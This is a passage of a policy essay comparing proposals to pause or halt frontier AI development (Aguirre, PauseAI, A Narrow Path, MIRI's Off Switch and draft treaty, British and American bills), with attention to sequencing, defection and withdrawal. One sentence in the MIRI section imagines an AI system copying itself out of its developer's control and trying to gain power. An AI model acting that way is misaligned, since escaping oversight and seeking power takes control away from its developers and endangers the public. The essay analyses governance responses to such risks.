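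The bill's summary includes a commitment to international agreements but mentions no compulsory meetings or progress reports. Presidents have a lot of freedom in foreign negotiations, so how this commitment is carried out would probably depend on the president. The government could use export controls without any treaty, since American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### A pause that the United States could withdraw

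Aguirre's example, in the appendix to Keep the Future Human, begins with the president instead of Congress. The US executive asks companies, on national security grounds, to "cease and desist" from new training runs that might exceed Aguirre's cap. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there, or use chips manufactured there. The last criterion covers fewer companies than it might seem to, because most of the advanced chips that American companies design are made in Taiwan.

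At the same time, the US government would open talks with other countries that host AI development. It would urge them to pause too and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. It would introduce registration and chip controls, which Aguirre wants within about a year, without waiting for their answer.

Next, the United States, China and any other countries able to make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency. Every member would have to impose requirements on its chip makers at least as strong as the American ones. Members would use export controls to keep high-end hardware from countries that stayed out. Finally, the agency and its members would agree on legally binding limits on computing.

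It is unclear whether ignoring the American pause would be illegal before that step. "Cease and desist" sounds like an order, but the appendix describes the government as making a request.

Aguirre offers this sequence as one example and does not argue for it step by step in the appendix. The option to withdraw is presumably meant to address the fear of falling behind a country that refuses to stop. Starting early would also have caused little disruption in 2025, when no company had trained a model above the cap.

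The first two steps can rely on executive orders and existing agencies, which makes them quick to introduce and easy to undo. The appendix mentions a 2023 executive order with a slightly weaker registration rule, which the government has since rescinded. A new president could end the pause for reasons unrelated to other countries' behaviour.

A more basic objection to the threat to resume is that if a training run above the cap endangers American security, it still does so after another country refuses to pause. Lifting the pause would add a second dangerous project to the first. A supporter could reply that falling behind a rival is also dangerous, and that a president has to weigh the two dangers. The appendix gives no guidance on how to weigh them, and does not specify how many countries would have to refuse, how long they would have to decide, or what would count as compliance.

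Aguirre's tiers, in another appendix to the same essay, are stricter. They prohibit any model above the cap until an international agreement lifts it, with no exception if other countries refuse. The most natural reading of the two proposals together is that the president could withdraw the pause only until the tiers became law. A legislature that wanted to keep the threat of withdrawal after that would have to add an exception to the tiers.

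### Stopping now and agreeing later

PauseAI also wants individual countries to pause immediately, and expects competition to make a long national pause unrealistic. Unlike Aguirre, it does not use the prospect of resuming as a threat. It would allow training to resume once people know how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, in which case the pause should be permanent. But PauseAI does not say in its proposal what a country should do if its rivals carry on while the safety problem remains unsolved, although it considers this likely.

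PauseAI leaves limits on publishing better training methods and limits on more powerful hardware until later, because it considers training still expensive enough for governments to control by tracking chips. It expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on a home computer. If governments wait, they can still lower a limit on computing power, but they cannot recall a method that researchers have already published. The MIRI agreement would restrict research at the same time as large training runs.

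The proposal's language on diplomacy has apparently become more impatient since 2024. A newer version criticizes the AI summits for producing nothing legally binding, and calls for a fast way to make treaties that no single country can veto. It also calls for every country to take part, which may be hard to achieve quickly.

*A Narrow Path* proposes that countries adopt Phase 0 immediately because nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. ControlAI wanted countries to coordinate their response and saw dangers in a single power imposing one on the rest. Phase 2 would begin once the international institutions of Phase 1 were stable. The plan aims for the measures to hold for 20 years but does not set them to expire then.

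The critic who examined the plan from China's side thought it dealt with defection too late. The plan doesn't address countries that break their promises until Phase 1, but a country starts weighing the benefits of leaving as soon as it joins. China has a reason to cooperate while it needs foreign chips. As its own industry improves, it will have less to lose by leaving, as is already the case for the United States. The critic would offer rewards from the beginning, such as access to advanced chips and a share in the profits of safe AI, together with sanctions for leaving.

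### MIRI's Off Switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda published six months before the draft agreement, MIRI's team explained why it preferred to build capacity first (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher want humanity to stop developing the most advanced AI worldwide, possibly for decades, which they call a Halt. They did not think enough people supported one, so they mainly asked for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments carry out a Halt if they decided to.

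Besides a way to shut down a data centre, governments would need to know where the chips are, have legal authority to stop a project, and agree on who gives the order. One component could be a control described in Keep the Future Human, which stops a model when a chip's governor withholds permission to continue.

The switch could have several levels. Governments might stop a single type of work for a few months, or nearly all advanced development for decades. Barnett and Scher suggest that a minimal version could operate in the United States alone. They also ask, but do not answer, whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it.

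Their case for this order is that people can support the Off Switch without supporting the Halt. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may still want the government to be able to stop a terrorist's AI project. Starting with the Off Switch also gives governments time to develop ways of verifying compliance before anyone has to stop. They will need these because, as the speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a possible treaty, points out, a country will want to check that others are following the rules.

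A Halt could begin with an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control and trying to gain power. Governments would deal with the immediate danger, then pause development for months or years while they prepared a longer moratorium. They could also start with the pause, without an emergency.

Barnett and Scher leave open whether the United States should pause before other countries. A domestic pause might be easier to arrange, would buy time for negotiations, and would show that the country took the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice. It would not be stable for long, because other countries would keep improving their systems. The alternatives are for all countries to pause at once or for the United States to make others pause first. Barnett and Scher think the choice depends partly on the size of the American lead. A domestic pause may be enough in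 the short term if the lead is large, but China has to be included from the start if it is small.

MIRI's later figures suggest that the lead is small. In November 2025, the team estimated that a US pause would gain around six months. The draft agreement gives states 120 days to move their chips into monitored facilities. If the American pause had to last until the move was finished, diplomats would have about two months to negotiate the treaty, compared with nine years for the START treaty. Building the monitoring system beforehand would shorten the time one country had to pause alone.

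### What MIRI asks one country to do first

A country following MIRI's advice would not have to stop its own developers before a treaty. Appendix B of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists domestic measures that governments could start immediately, mostly with the United States in mind:

- AI companies would give key officials confidential information about important new developments.
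- A government team would assess existing and planned models, identify milestones in AI development, and prepare a response before companies reached them.
- A White House-led body would coordinate strategy.
- An executive agency would study what advanced AI means for national security, including what happens if AI speeds up its own development.
- Officials would rehearse their response to serious incidents.

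Other parts of the appendix cover chip tracking, research into hardware controls, training for inspectors, and hotlines between American and Chinese officials. The appendix also recommends that governments avoid steps that would make an agreement harder, such as building secret data centres. The closest thing to a restriction on AI itself is a recommendation to regulate interactions between AI agents as their abilities develop. These measures are much less demanding than either bill, and a government could complete them all without delaying any training runs.

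Appendix C describes one possible route to the agreement in six stages, without dates. MIRI's team calls it "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What happens | Is large-scale training banned? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips and research | No |
| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential information each year, and give notice of major training runs | No |
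| 3 | They lead negotiations on the ban and test ways of verifying it | No |
| 4 | Countries put the agreement into effect | Yes |
| 5 | Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous | Yes |
| 6 | Countries introduce superintelligence safely | Only as far as safety requires |

The early stages are meant to build trust. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. This would build on their 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. MIRI's team points out that arms control has historically developed in similar steps, and that a gradual approach lets governments act before there is support for a full agreement.

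The best argument against this order comes from the same paper, in which MIRI's team rejects waiting and pausing later because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Delay also lets chips spread to more places and gives governments time to build secret facilities. All of this could happen during the first three stages of Appendix C, when companies remain free to train larger models.

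MIRI's team could reply that it would prefer an agreement now and describes the stages only because governments are not ready to sign one. That explains the slow start but does not remove the danger. An Off Switch also helps only if governments use it in time. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms would be costly and that using it too late would be fatal, and they treat the question of when to use it as unsolved. The British and American bills would avoid this problem for superintelligence because their bans would already be in force.

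### Leaving the first phase

In MIRI's plan, a country's first phase ends when it joins the agreement, which would be hard to leave. The agreement has no expiry date. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, it has to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. By contrast, an American president could end Aguirre's first pause with an announcement.

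Both proposals would put pressure on countries that stay out. The treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It* would deny non-members any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Under MIRI's agreement, non-members could face sanctions or military action if they tried to build superintelligence.

MIRI's team nevertheless expects the restrictions to end. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of success in solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

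Neither bill includes a comparable way to end its ban. The British definition depends on the damage a system could do, so it would cover even a superintelligence that everyone trusted. If Britain passed the bill, then joined the MIRI agreement, and decades later agreed with the other members that superintelligence had become safe, building one in Britain would still be a crime until Parliament changed the law.
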